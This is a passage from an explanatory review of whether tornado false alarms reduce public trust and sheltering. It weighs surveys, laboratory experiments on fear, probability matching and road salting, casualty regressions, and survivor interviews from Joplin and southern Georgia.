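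The relief is unsurprising, since people who learn that no tornado is coming would feel it whatever they thought of the forecaster. And the question didn't specify whom they were grateful to. The result for anger is more informative, because anger and contempt should have risen if people saw false alarms as incompetence or deceit, and neither did. But these are recollections of how people usually feel, not measurements taken after a particular warning.

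Residents of the town of Carnation reacted differently to another kind of false alarm. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, in the magazine Nautilus, describes how a crew there accidentally set off an emergency siren that blared for more than 40 minutes. It was the first of eight false alarms in four years, and they left residents with lingering stress and anxiety. Everyone in town would have noticed the siren, and there was no threatening storm to excuse the mistake. About 7% of Trainor's respondents had this sort of malfunction in mind, and it is a poor guide to how people react when a forecaster warns of a dangerous storm that then weakens.

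Lim and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed with six statements about how false alarms affect them:

| "After receiving false alarms, I am more..." | Agree |
|---|---|
| likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions | 57.9% |
| likely to seek additional information before deciding whether to act | 55% |
| likely to prepare for the next warning | 49.5% |
| likely to share future warnings | 49.1% |
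| critical of future warnings | 44.3% |
| likely to second-guess future warnings | 38.3% |

More people said a false alarm would make them listen better than said it would make them more critical, but it's hard to see why it would improve anyone's listening. People tend to agree with survey statements, especially ones that sound virtuous, so many of the 58% may have meant only that they take warnings seriously. The average answers were all close to neutral, and about 31% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with any of the six statements.

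The second row may be the most worrying. The share of respondents who agreed they would follow directions and the share who agreed they would look for more information first add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have agreed with both. With ten minutes' notice, checking a second source can use up the time needed to reach a shelter. People who do this may still trust forecasters, but they may not be in a shelter when the tornado arrives.

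Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted on a past alert. In response, 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate, but 1,341 had not believed the storm was a threat, and 868 said previous experience indicated they were not in danger. That last answer could well reflect the cry-wolf effect without any loss of trust, if people had concluded that tornadoes don't hit their street.

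Mobile home residents, who are in much more danger from a tornado, were less inclined to second-guess warnings than people in fixed homes, and they rated false alarms as slightly less frequent. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in southern Georgia on one day in January 2017, and found that they too had taken the threat seriously. The survivors had followed it closely as it developed, even though the local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, which should have numbed them if overwarning has that effect within hours. Many had no safe place to go. Thirteen lived in manufactured homes, and neither of the parks where people died had a storm shelter.

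Demuth and colleagues object that researchers usually infer complacency when people don't shelter, even though those people may have been unable to. But their own evidence is biased, because people who have just survived a deadly tornado are unlikely to remember dismissing the danger, and the interviews could not include anyone who ignored the warnings and died.

### Whether false alarms cost forecasters trust

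Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in local weather providers from 1 to 5. For each extra point of trust, the odds of rating false alarms as more frequent were about a quarter lower, after adjusting for age, race, the county's false alarm record and several other factors. The county's record made no significant difference. Trainor and colleagues interpret this to mean that people who like their forecasters judge them leniently. In the cry-wolf effect, the influence would run the other way, with false alarms reducing trust. Trainor and colleagues think that both probably happen, but one round of interviews can't separate them.

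In their results, trust was also slightly lower in counties with a higher *recorded* false-alarm ratio (a correlation of −0.12). This bears more directly on the second link. A respondent's lack of trust can't have caused the county's record, so leniency doesn't explain the correlation. Yet respondents in those counties barely rated false alarms as more frequent. False alarms may reduce trust slightly without people keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way. Those with higher ratios also had more tornadoes and a larger share of nonwhite respondents.

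The most direct test of the whole route from false alarms to lost trust to a weaker response is by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. The survey behind it appears to be the one that Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) describe in a conference abstract of the same title. They questioned 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions over the internet in September 2012, with a sample balanced to match the census, and compared the answers with the Weather Service's records. Their analysis follows a chain much like the one in the first section:

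1. They checked whether people's impressions of the warning system's accuracy reflect its record. In part they do, and knowledge and demographic characteristics also matter.
2. They checked whether people who think the system makes more errors trust the Weather Service less. They do.
3. They gave people a hypothetical tornado warning and asked how they would respond. People who trusted the Weather Service more were likelier to choose protective action.

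The result at the first step and the near-zero correlations in the other two surveys would all make sense if a bad record makes people only slightly more likely to think their warnings are inaccurate. A weak relationship can be clear in a sample of 4,006 people and go undetected in a sample of 804. Trainor's correlation of 0.075 was in the expected direction, and the southeastern surveys covered counties with nearly uniform records.

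One weakness of the second and third steps is that the same people gave all the answers in one sitting. Someone who is suspicious of government agencies in general will probably rate the warnings as inaccurate, express little trust and say they would ignore the next one, even if false alarms had no effect on their views. The third step also concerns what people say they would do. When Trainor and colleagues asked about real warnings, trust did not significantly predict whether people had acted.

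Ripberger and colleagues studied both false alarms and missed events and, according to Lim and colleagues, found that both reduce trust. This matters for the choice of warning threshold. If only false alarms reduced trust, forecasters could regain some by warning less often. If missed tornadoes reduce it too, warning less often would raise trust through fewer false alarms but lower it through more misses, and the net effect would depend on which is larger.

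In the worked example from the previous section, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.2 prevented 87 false alarms and left 16 more tornadoes without a warning. If each false alarm reduces trust by one fixed amount and each missed tornado by another, the stricter threshold raises trust only if a missed tornado reduces it by less than about five false alarms do. That seems doubtful, because two-thirds of Trainor's respondents hardly seem to have noticed false alarms. A tornado without a warning makes the news, and in Michigan in 2026 it led two senators to write a letter. But a typical resident experiences far more false alarms than missed tornadoes, and may never be in the path of a missed one.

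Surveys are a poor way to test whether inaccurate forecasts reduce trust, because researchers can't randomly assign people to a county with bad forecasts. Experiments with simulated forecasts come close to doing this. *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) cites laboratory work in which people's trust fell as forecasts became less accurate, but fell less when the forecasts included a numerical probability.

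## How a false alarm could lower response: learning and laboratory tests

Laboratory experiments on false alarms came from several ideas about why a false alarm would make people less likely to respond to later warnings. These ideas differ on who will stop responding and how soon.

### Fear that wears off

In the false alarm experiments in Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), participants waited for an electric shock. If the experimenter cancelled the shock and later announced a similar one, participants found the new warning less credible and feared it less. If people protect themselves because they are afraid, they should also protect themselves less after a false alarm.

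On this account, a single false alarm is enough to weaken later response, and the effect should spread to any threat that resembles the cancelled one. When people decide may matter too. In one set-up, three warnings (A, B and C) filled the three minutes before the shock, and people could protect themselves at any point. Breznitz found that most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A came on, when they had little to base the decision on except what happened last time.

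A weaker fear reaction doesn't always mean that someone doubts the warning, though. Hess and Breznitz told 96 people to expect an unavoidable shock in six minutes, and gave half of them a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. That half had calmer heart rates as the shock approached, although it was just as certain for them as for the others.

Breznitz also tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a short briefing note that draws on Breznitz's work, says that people who understand why an alarm was false will usually respond just as well to the next one. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites research on car warning systems in which drivers were more tolerant of a false alarm when they could recognize its cause. If that holds for storms,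 telling residents why no tornado came could be a cheap remedy.

### Responding as often as the alarm is right

People may instead respond to an alarm about as often as they expect it to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 undergraduates work at a demanding task while aircraft cockpit alarms sounded. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to that share. The other 10% followed an all-or-none rule.

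Matching is usually a poor strategy. Suppose that people lose 1 unit by responding to an alarm and 10 units by being hit unprotected, and that a quarter of alarms are true. Someone who always responds loses 1 unit per alarm, and someone who never responds loses 2.5 on average. A matcher, who responds to a random quarter of alarms, loses about 2.1, so matching gives up most of the benefit of responding. The students may have had a better reason to ignore some alarms, since they presumably lost ground on their main task whenever they attended to one. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the experiment, reports that the difficulty of that task and the urgency of the alarm also changed response rates modestly.

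If residents matched, sheltering for the same percentage of warnings as turn out to be correct, the cry-wolf effect would be real, but forecasters would have almost no reason to warn less often. In the worked tornado example, forecasters using a threshold of 0.8 warn of 66 of 100 tornadoes, and 26% of their warnings are correct. A resident who shelters for 26% of warnings would shelter during about 17 of the 100 tornadoes. At the stricter threshold of 1.2, forecasters warn of 50 tornadoes and 32% of warnings are correct, so the resident would shelter during about 16. The resident would respond to a larger share of warnings, but the extra missed tornadoes would roughly offset that gain.

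### Paying for nothing

Acting on a false alarm also wastes money and time. LeClerc ran an experiment in which students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. A computerized decision aid showed them when salting was worthwhile. Salt was cheap compared with the penalty for icy roads, so even when the students had the more accurate of the forecasts used in the experiment, the aid recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, and on 25 of those it didn't freeze. The advice was sound, but on average the students abandoned it after only three nights. LeClerc thinks they felt they were wasting their money.

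Two older findings from psychology make this plausible. People who must choose between a certain loss and a possible larger one tend to gamble, and deciding whether to evacuate or buy salt is such a choice. People also tend to treat an unlikely event as less likely after living through many occasions when it didn't happen than after being told the odds.

If people respond less because a false alarm wasted their time and money, response should fall mainly among those who acted on the earlier warning, and it should fall more after a hurricane evacuation than after ten minutes in a basement. Fading fear would lower response whether or not people had acted.

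### Learning from a run of false alarms

A person could also lose confidence in warnings by reasoning from evidence. Suppose every warning system is either good, with 25% of its warnings correct, or useless, with 5% correct. A newcomer to the area thinks the local office is equally likely to run either kind.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the odds that the system is good by how much likelier each warning's outcome was under a good system than under a useless one. False alarms make up 75% of the good system's warnings and 95% of the useless one's, so each false alarm multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. After five false alarms in a row, the odds fall from 1 to 1 to about 0.31 to 1 (0.79⁵), which lowers the newcomer's belief that the system is good from 50% to about 23%.

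This rapid loss of trust is rational. It is also easy to reverse, because one correct warning multiplies the odds by 25/5, which undoes more than five false alarms and brings the belief back up to about 61%.

But many people don't judge warnings by whether a tornado touched down somewhere in the area. Suppose they go only by whether their own house was hit, and that this happens in 1% of a good system's warnings and 0.1% of a useless one's. They then learn very little from a warning after which their house isn't hit, because that outcome is almost equally likely under both systems (99% against 99.9%). Ten such warnings in a row would lower their belief that the system is good only from 50% to about 48%. Lowering it to 23% would take about 130. The average southeastern county in the survey by Lim and colleagues had 13 warnings in five years, so at that rate 130 would take half a century.

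These numbers are invented, and real people don't update their beliefs by formula, but the example shows that slow learning can be rational. Residents whose opinion of the warnings hardly depends on the county's false alarm record may be ignoring the evidence, or they may be judging the warnings by a test for which that record is very weak evidence.

Whether someone acts on a warning also depends on how likely it must be to be right before they will shelter. In the first version of the example, the newcomer first thinks the next warning has a 15% chance of being right, and after five false alarms thinks it has just under 10%. Someone who shelters only when the chance is above 10% would then stop, but someone who shelters at anything above 4% would continue through any number of false alarms, because even a useless system is right 5% of the time. Rational learning therefore produces a cry-wolf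 effect mainly in people who were already close to not sheltering.

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) applies game theory to evacuees who get repeated orders to leave, some because of a real threat and others because of a drill or a false bomb threat. People who know that an alarm was a drill learn nothing from it about how well the authorities detect danger, but people who don't know will count it as a false alarm.

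### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used the road-salting task to vary false alarms directly. LeClerc's dissertation gives the details. The researchers recruited 388 students and analyzed the results of 354. In pretend money, salting cost $1,000 a night and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. Students could win a small cash prize for doing well.

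Everyone faced the same 60 nights, and it froze on 18 of them. Most participants got a temperature forecast and a recommendation from the decision aid, and the researchers changed how likely a freeze had to be before the aid recommended salt:

| Aid advises salting at | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
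| 20% (the best rule) | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Half of these participants also saw the probability of a freeze. A control group saw the temperature forecast but received no advice. The compliance score compares how often people made the choice the aid advised with how often the control group made the same choice, so a score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

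| Aid advises salting at | Trust (1–6), advice only | Trust, advice and probability | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The experiment showed a moderate cry-wolf effect. Across both kinds of forecast, as the false alarm ratio fell from 68% to 60%, trust rose from 2.33 to 2.74 and compliance rose from 1.05 to 1.17. LeClerc knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had shown a false alarm effect in weather decisions.

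With the fewest false alarms, however, trust stayed high and compliance fell sharply. LeClerc suggests that the missed freezes made people less willing to follow the advice. A simpler reason may be that the aid advised against salting on 45 nights at the 40% setting, and people who salted anyway were counted as not complying. They were being more careful than the aid advised, not ignoring a warning.

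Roulston and Smith suggested that forecasters should warn less often when the public is intolerant of false alarms. LeClerc compared people whose decision aid followed the best rule with people whose aid followed the 30% rule, and showed neither group a probability. The 30% rule cut false alarms from 29 to 18, but this made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. The false alarm ratio fell by only four percentage points, because the aid also gave fewer correct recommendations. Tornado forecasters who raise their warning threshold also lose correct warnings along with false alarms.

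That comparison involved 73 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The analysis also left out anyone who salted on all 60 nights, because salting every night guaranteed a cash prize in some conditions. Dropping these people, whom false alarms had not discouraged, may have made the cry-wolf effect look somewhat larger.

### Protection over ten seasons

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, run online with 2,000 UK residents. The experiment also separated false alarms from missed events, which LeClerc's design could not do.

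Participants played ten rounds, each representing a season. In each, they had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if extreme weather came and they had no protection. They saw a forecast of how likely an extreme season was, which included a warning if the chance was 60% or more, and then named the most they would pay for full protection. At the end, the computer picked one season to count and drew a random price. Anyone who had offered at least that much bought protection at that price. Offering less couldn't lower the price, so participants did best to name what protection was worth to them.

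One group got accurate forecasts for the first nine seasons. For another group, the forecasts overstated the risk in many seasons, and for a third they understated it. In the tenth season everyone got an accurate forecast, and the researchers compared what people offered. The counts and ratios here follow from the rates they report:

| Forecasts in seasons 1–9 | False alarms | Share of warnings that were false | Missed events | Offer after a warning | Offer without a warning |
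|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.2 | 25% | 1.2 | 330 | 170 |
| Too many warnings | 4.3 | 58% | 1.3 | 305 | 170 |
| Too few warnings | 1.2 | 81% | 4.2 | 349 | 202 |

People who had lived with too many warnings offered 25 points (about 8%) less after a warning than the other group did. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.2 standard deviations. In seasons without a warning, both groups offered the same.

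The third group saw few warnings, and about four in five of those were false, the highest false alarm ratio of any group. Its members still offered the most when a warning came, so they can't have been reacting to the ratio, which they had little chance to learn from only one or two warnings each. They may have been reacting to the low number of false alarms, or to the four or so seasons in which disaster struck without a warning and showed them how common extreme weather was. If real residents are like these participants, the official false alarm ratio (FAR) could be a poor guide to how much credibility a forecast office has lost.

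The group with too many warnings also cut its offers by much less than the forecasts' errors justified. Its warnings gave an average chance of about 70% and came true a little over 40% of the time. Someone who had worked this out and went by average payoffs would have cut the offer by about 150 points, but the actual cut was a sixth of that. These forecasts were misleading, since they gave a 60% chance when the true risk was 15%, so participants had more reason to discount them than residents have to discount a tornado warning that doesn't overstate the risk.

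The distrust that did develop lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as those in the last three, whereas recent missed events mattered more than early ones. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that people don't regain trust in the warning once they have lost it, but a ten-minute experiment is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion.

Driving studies have less consistent results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports an experiment in which sounds alerted people to hazards in road scenes, and some of the alerts were false. Participants ignored the alerts whether their reliability was high or low. Some earlier driving studies found that false alarms lower compliance, while others found about the same compliance at different false alarm rates. One even found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore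 an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a critical event. People in a driving task can look at the road for themselves, much as a resident who can see the sky can look for a storm.

### Adding a probability

In the salting experiment, a probability did more good than a cut in false alarms. Among people whose aid used the best rule, those who also saw the chance of a freeze complied more (1.20 against 1.11) and made better decisions. Trust also rose, though that difference could be chance. In terms of the average cost per night that each person's choices implied, the groups came out like this:

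| Group | Average cost per night |
|---|---|
| No advice | $1,084 |
| Best rule | $1,050 |
| Fewer false alarms (30% rule) | $1,033 |
| Best rule with a probability | $991 |
| Following the best rule exactly | $920 |

Giving the probability saved about $59 a night, compared with $16 for the stricter rule. One likely reason is that a forecast of a 30% chance isn't wrong if the freeze doesn't come, whereas advice to apply salt feels wrong. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* likewise argues that compliance with volcano alerts suffers most when people take them as yes-or-no predictions. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of elevated risk, as fire-danger ratings do.

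Stating a probability in a warning doesn't fully prevent the cry-wolf effect. Everyone in the UK experiment saw probabilities, and false alarms still lowered their offers. But as the stated chance rose, people who got too many warnings raised their offers just as steeply as people who got accurate forecasts. The stated chance also affected offers more than the history of false alarms did. People who got too many warnings seem to have trusted every warning a little less while still telling strong ones from weak ones.

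Giving people an accurate probability can discourage them from acting when the danger is serious but unlikely. In LeClerc's earlier salting experiments, people who saw that the chance of a freeze was around 17% to 23% salted less often than people who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. The problem could be much worse for tornadoes, because the chance that a warned storm hits a particular house is far below 1%. A forecaster who published that figure might keep the public's trust, but fewer people might take shelter.

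### What a laboratory leaves out

The participants always knew when an alarm had been false, because the computer showed them the weather after every decision. They also saw dozens of outcomes in one sitting, whereas real residents wait months between warnings and may not learn how each one turned out. The experiments therefore tested only how people respond once they have noticed false alarms, and in that respect they probably exaggerate the effect.

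In other respects, the experiments may understate the effect. Nobody in the salting task or the UK experiment was in danger, and participants could lose at most a few dollars or pounds. A false alarm led to a small deduction, while a family that evacuates for a storm that misses may spend a night in a motel. Participants also decided alone. Residents see whether their neighbors are leaving, and hear them complain afterwards if the storm missed. One skeptical neighbor could spread doubt through a whole street after a single false alarm, and a careful one could persuade people to act whatever they thought of the last warning.

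Breznitz's experiments did involve real fear, but participants waiting for a timed shock had no neighbors to watch and no darkening sky to check. His idea that people act less because they fear less also fits badly with what some residents of Carnation told Nautilus after their siren's string of false alarms. One said that the siren would still have set off a rush of panic, but that she would have waited to find out whether it was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore".

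## Tornado warnings: sheltering and deaths where false alarms are common

In the laboratory, people who had seen many false alarms followed the next warning slightly less often. It is harder to tell whether this happens with real tornado warnings, because nobody counts how many people take shelter. Researchers instead compare deaths and injuries in places with many false alarms and places with few, or ask people what they did, or would do, when a warning came.

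### Deaths and injuries

The best-known comparison is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. They tested whether regional differences in the false alarm ratio help explain casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The effect persisted when they calculated the ratio for different areas and periods. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

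They describe a closely related analysis in more detail in a book chapter, *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010). For each of about 20,600 tornadoes, they took all the warnings issued in the same state over the previous 12 months and worked out what share had been false. Their model also allowed for other things that could make a tornado deadlier:

- the tornado's damage rating, the length of its path, and the time of day, month and part of the week when it struck
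- the area's population density, and its residents' age, sex, race, income, schooling and commuting time
- the share of homes that were mobile homes, and the share of people living in rural areas
- how long before the tornado the warning came
- the year, to absorb nationwide changes such as the spread of the internet

In this kind of model, expected deaths are an exponential function of the weighted sum of these factors, so a change in any one of them multiplies expected deaths. The weight on the false alarm ratio was 0.784, and the ratio's standard deviation was 11.7 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio therefore multiplies expected deaths by exp(0.784 × 0.117), or about 1.10. The same increase raises injuries by 9%.

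A 10% increase in deaths is below the range in the 2009 paper. Tornadoes killed about 59 people a year between 1996 and 2006, so a 10% rise nationwide would mean about six more deaths a year. Other factors matter more. An increase of one standard deviation in mobile homes was associated with 36% more deaths, and an overnight tornado killed nearly 2.5 times as many people as a similar one in the early afternoon.

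Even the 10% estimate is less certain than the number of tornadoes suggests. Only 347 of them killed anyone, and 41 caused half of the deaths. The standard error implies a range from about 1% to 19%. The true range is probably wider, because all the tornadoes in one state's outbreak share nearly the same false alarm ratio and so aren't independent tests.

The same model also produced the implausible estimate that tornadoes with 16 to 20 minutes' notice killed 57% more people than tornadoes with no warning. Sutter and Simmons think this may be an anomaly caused by a handful of very deadly tornadoes that had early warnings. If so, a few storms can also create or hide a 10% effect of false alarms. The estimated effect of false alarms on injuries is in the same direction as the effect on deaths, and it is more reliable because 1,988 tornadoes injured someone.

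Casualties are also only indirect evidence of what people did. In 1987 a tornado killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, although forecasters had issued a warning 22 minutes earlier. Many residents watched Spanish-language television networks that didn't broadcast the warning. National records list the tornado as having a timely warning, but the people who died may not have heard it, so their deaths may not reflect distrust of warnings.

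Mobile homes show that tornado death rates can differ greatly between groups that report similar responses to warnings. They made up 7.6% of American homes in 2000 but accounted for 43% of tornado deaths between 1985 and 2007. Sutter and Simmons put the death rate in them at at least ten times the rate in permanent homes. Yet in the southeastern surveys by Lim and colleagues, mobile home residents were about as likely as other people to say they had acted on an alert. They die more often mainly because their homes break apart. The casualty model allows for mobile homes, but it can't allow for every local feature that makes tornadoes deadlier, such as rain that hides the funnel or a long drive to a hospital. If those features are common in states with high false alarm ratios, the model will overstate the number of deaths caused by false alarms.

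Tornado deaths could also lead to more false alarms, because forecasters in a state where tornadoes often kill people may issue warnings on weaker evidence. High false alarm ratios and high death tolls would then occur together even if every resident obeyed every warning.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* reports that false alarms and lead times affect casualties by about the same amount. If these estimates are right, they support the paper's conclusion that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by changing its warning threshold, either to detect more tornadoes with more false alarms or to issue fewer false alarms and miss more tornadoes.

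In the worked tornado example, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.2 cut the FAR by 7 percentage points and left 16 more of every 100 tornadoes without a warning. Assume that a warning reduces a tornado's expected deaths by 40%, roughly the average that Sutter and Simmons found for lead times of 6 to 15 minutes. If there were no cry-wolf effect, the stricter threshold would then raise deaths by about 9%. But the lower FAR reduces deaths by about 5% on the chapter's estimate, and by about 14% on the highest estimate in the 2009 paper. The net effect would be between a 3% rise and a 7% fall in deaths.

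### What people did in real storms

In their telephone survey, Trainor and colleagues also asked whether people had done anything in the recent storm to protect themselves, their family or their property, and compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have acted.

Each percentage point on the ratio changed the logarithm of the odds of acting by −0.020. For a rise of 10 points the odds are therefore multiplied by exp(−0.20), or about 0.82. A second model separated the kinds of action and compared each with doing nothing:

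| Response | Coefficient per point of FAR | Effect of 10 more points on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Any protective action | −0.020 | × 0.82 |
| Looking for information or protecting property | −0.027 | × 0.76 |
| Sheltering | −0.049 | × 0.61 |

The last row shows a large effect. Among people who either shelter or do nothing, if half shelter in one county, only 38% would shelter in a similar county with a ratio 10 points higher.

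An effect of that size would fit the casualty estimates. If 60% of people shelter, and sheltering cuts a person's risk of death by 80%, the coefficient for sheltering implies that an 11.7-point rise in the false alarm ratio would lower the share who shelter to about 46%. Deaths would then rise by about 22%, which is within the 2009 paper's range of 12% to 29%. The 60% and 80% are invented, so the match proves little, but it shows that the two results can be roughly consistent in size.

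Trainor and colleagues call their findings the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behavior, and they urge "significant caution" in interpreting them. Caution is justified because they surveyed people after only 17 events, so the 804 households have at most 17 different false alarm ratios among them. Other differences between those places could explain the result. The counties included one in Kansas where a tornado rated EF4 struck, the Bronx, and Denver, where the warning was a false alarm. The model doesn't account for how strong the tornado was or whether people had a basement or storm shelter.

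Another problem is that the three years used to calculate the ratio included the year of the surveyed storm, so the storm itself affected the ratio. A county with eight warnings in three years, seven of them false, has a ratio of 88%. If the surveyed storm was its one real tornado, the ratio would have been 100% had that tornado never formed. People are presumably more likely to shelter when a tornado really is approaching, so some of the link between high ratios and inaction could come from the surveyed storm rather than from memories of earlier ones. This can't explain the whole link, though, because only 72 respondents lived where the event had clearly been a false alarm.

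The estimates also come from fewer people than the 804 who responded. Judging from the fit statistics, the first model included only about 370 of them and the second about 320, presumably because the rest had skipped at least one question.

The false alarm ratio was not the main influence on behavior. Having no family emergency plan cut the odds of acting by more than half, about as much as a 38-point rise in the ratio would. Having no children at home cut the odds slightly more.

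The most puzzling finding is that people who thought false alarms were frequent were no less likely to act. As described earlier, the county's record barely influenced what people thought of the warnings. So if false alarms did reduce sheltering, they did it without most people believing that false alarms were common. This could happen because people can get into the habit of not sheltering when the siren sounds, or pick up that habit from neighbors, without forming an opinion about forecasters. But it doesn't fit the explanation that people notice false alarms, lose trust and then stop responding. A hidden difference between the 17 places would explain the same pattern more simply.

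### No effect in the Southeast

Lim and colleagues ran a similar test in their southeastern surveys, asking whether people had taken physical action after receiving an alert about a past tornado, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies. They compared the answers with the county's false alarm ratio and number of warnings over five years, allowing for age, sex, race, income, children, type of home and state. Neither the ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted.

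These estimates are precise enough to conflict with the earlier survey. Ten more points on the false alarm ratio multiplied the odds of acting by about 1.06 in one pair of surveys (plausible range 0.97 to 1.15) and 1.03 in the other (0.94 to 1.13). The same calculation for the earlier survey, by Trainor and colleagues, gives 0.82 (0.71 to 0.94). The ranges hardly overlap, so at least one of the surveys is probably measuring something other than the effect of false alarms.

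People who *thought* false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with about 8% higher odds for every ten points on the scale measuring that belief. But people who thought tornado alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, by about 17% to 19% for every ten points. It would be odd if believing that warnings are often wrong and believing that they are usually right both made people take shelter.

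One explanation for the link between perceived false alarms and action is that some people give high answers to every question, including those about whether they acted. Another is that people who follow the weather closely are both more aware of false alarms and more careful. Or acting may be what makes people notice false alarms. Someone who took three children to the basement when no tornado came will remember the false alarm better than someone who slept through it. If so, the link doesn't show whether false alarms put people off acting.

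Lim and colleagues conclude that fears of a complacent public may be exaggerated, and that a forecaster who is unsure whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it. They add that this doesn't mean warning of every possible tornado. The survey gives them some support, but it relies on respondents' memories of storms that may have happened years earlier.

### Surveys of students and of intentions

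Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 undergraduates online at a large university in Nebraska. Lim and colleagues report that students in this survey who thought a larger share of warnings were false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, the opposite of the southeastern result. The Nebraska students also believed local myths about tornadoes, which led them to think their city was at less risk. A student who believes the city is protected will naturally expect most warnings to be wrong and see little reason to shelter. Belief in the myths could therefore explain both the higher estimates of false alarms and the lower likelihood of sheltering, even if experience with false alarms had no effect.

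Lindell, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptions and expected immediate reactions to tornado warning polygons*, asked people how they expected to react to a warning. Lim and colleagues describe the correlation between past experience with false alarms and expecting to shelter immediately as negative, very weak and not statistically significant.

The results line up like this:

| Survey | Response | Where the recorded ratio is higher | Among people who perceive or recall more false alarms |
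|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Action in a storm within the past month | Less action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Action after a past tornado alert | No clear difference | Slightly more action |
| Jauernic and Van Den Broeke | Seeking shelter | Not compared | Less sheltering |
| Lindell and colleagues | Expected response | Not compared | No clear difference |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Intended response to a hypothetical warning | Less, through lower trust | Less, through lower trust |

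Answers to hypothetical questions deserve less weight than reports of real behavior. But this difference in method can't explain the whole disagreement, because the two surveys of real behavior contradict each other.

### Joplin and southern Georgia

Interviews with survivors can show why people did or didn't take shelter, which a false-alarm ratio can't. Several groups of researchers interviewed survivors in Joplin after the 2011 tornado.

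*Predictors of compliance with tornado warnings issued in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011* (Paul, Stimers and Caldas, 2015) examined which residents had complied. According to Lim and colleagues, the study found that residents used to frequent false alarms had not responded promptly, and that the false alarms may have been one reason. Weather Service investigators reached a similar view in their 2011 assessment of the disaster. Most of the residents they spoke to had waited for some further sign of danger before sheltering, and frequent sirens had made many of them indifferent to the sound.

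Joplin is the case people cite most often for the cry-wolf effect, and it probably helped persuade forecasters to raise their warning threshold. It is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, because everybody in the town had heard much the same sirens, so there was no group with fewer false alarms for comparison. Local officials decide when to sound sirens, and can sound them when no tornado warning covers the whole town. A resident who has grown tired of sirens may still act on a warning from a television forecaster. Waiting for confirmation is also different from ignoring a warning, although it can be just as deadly when a tornado is minutes away.

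Demuth and colleagues give fuller accounts from survivors of the two Georgia tornadoes of 2017. One struck Adel at 3:29 in the morning, 19 minutes after the warning. The other began that afternoon, in the same minute that forecasters issued the warning for Albany, though they had already warned the neighboring counties. The researchers found that in 22 of the 23 cases, people followed the threat and did what they could about it. One man had measured the distance from his house to the surrounding trees the day before, to work out which room was safest.

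The exception was a man they call Frank, who sounds like the villagers in the fable. He had received many tornado warnings, and the tornadoes had "always gone around us". When the warning for Albany arrived on his phone, he stayed in his recliner. The tornado killed his next-door neighbor. Afterwards he said the warning had been good enough and he would listen next time.

His wife had presumably lived through many of the same false alarms, and she got the same alert, but she went into the hallway and told him to join her. False alarms may have contributed to his decision, but they can't fully explain it if two people in one house reacted in opposite ways. Demuth and colleagues attribute his choice to optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. He believed there was a tornado but doubted that it would hit him, which is a fairly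 accurate belief for any single warning.

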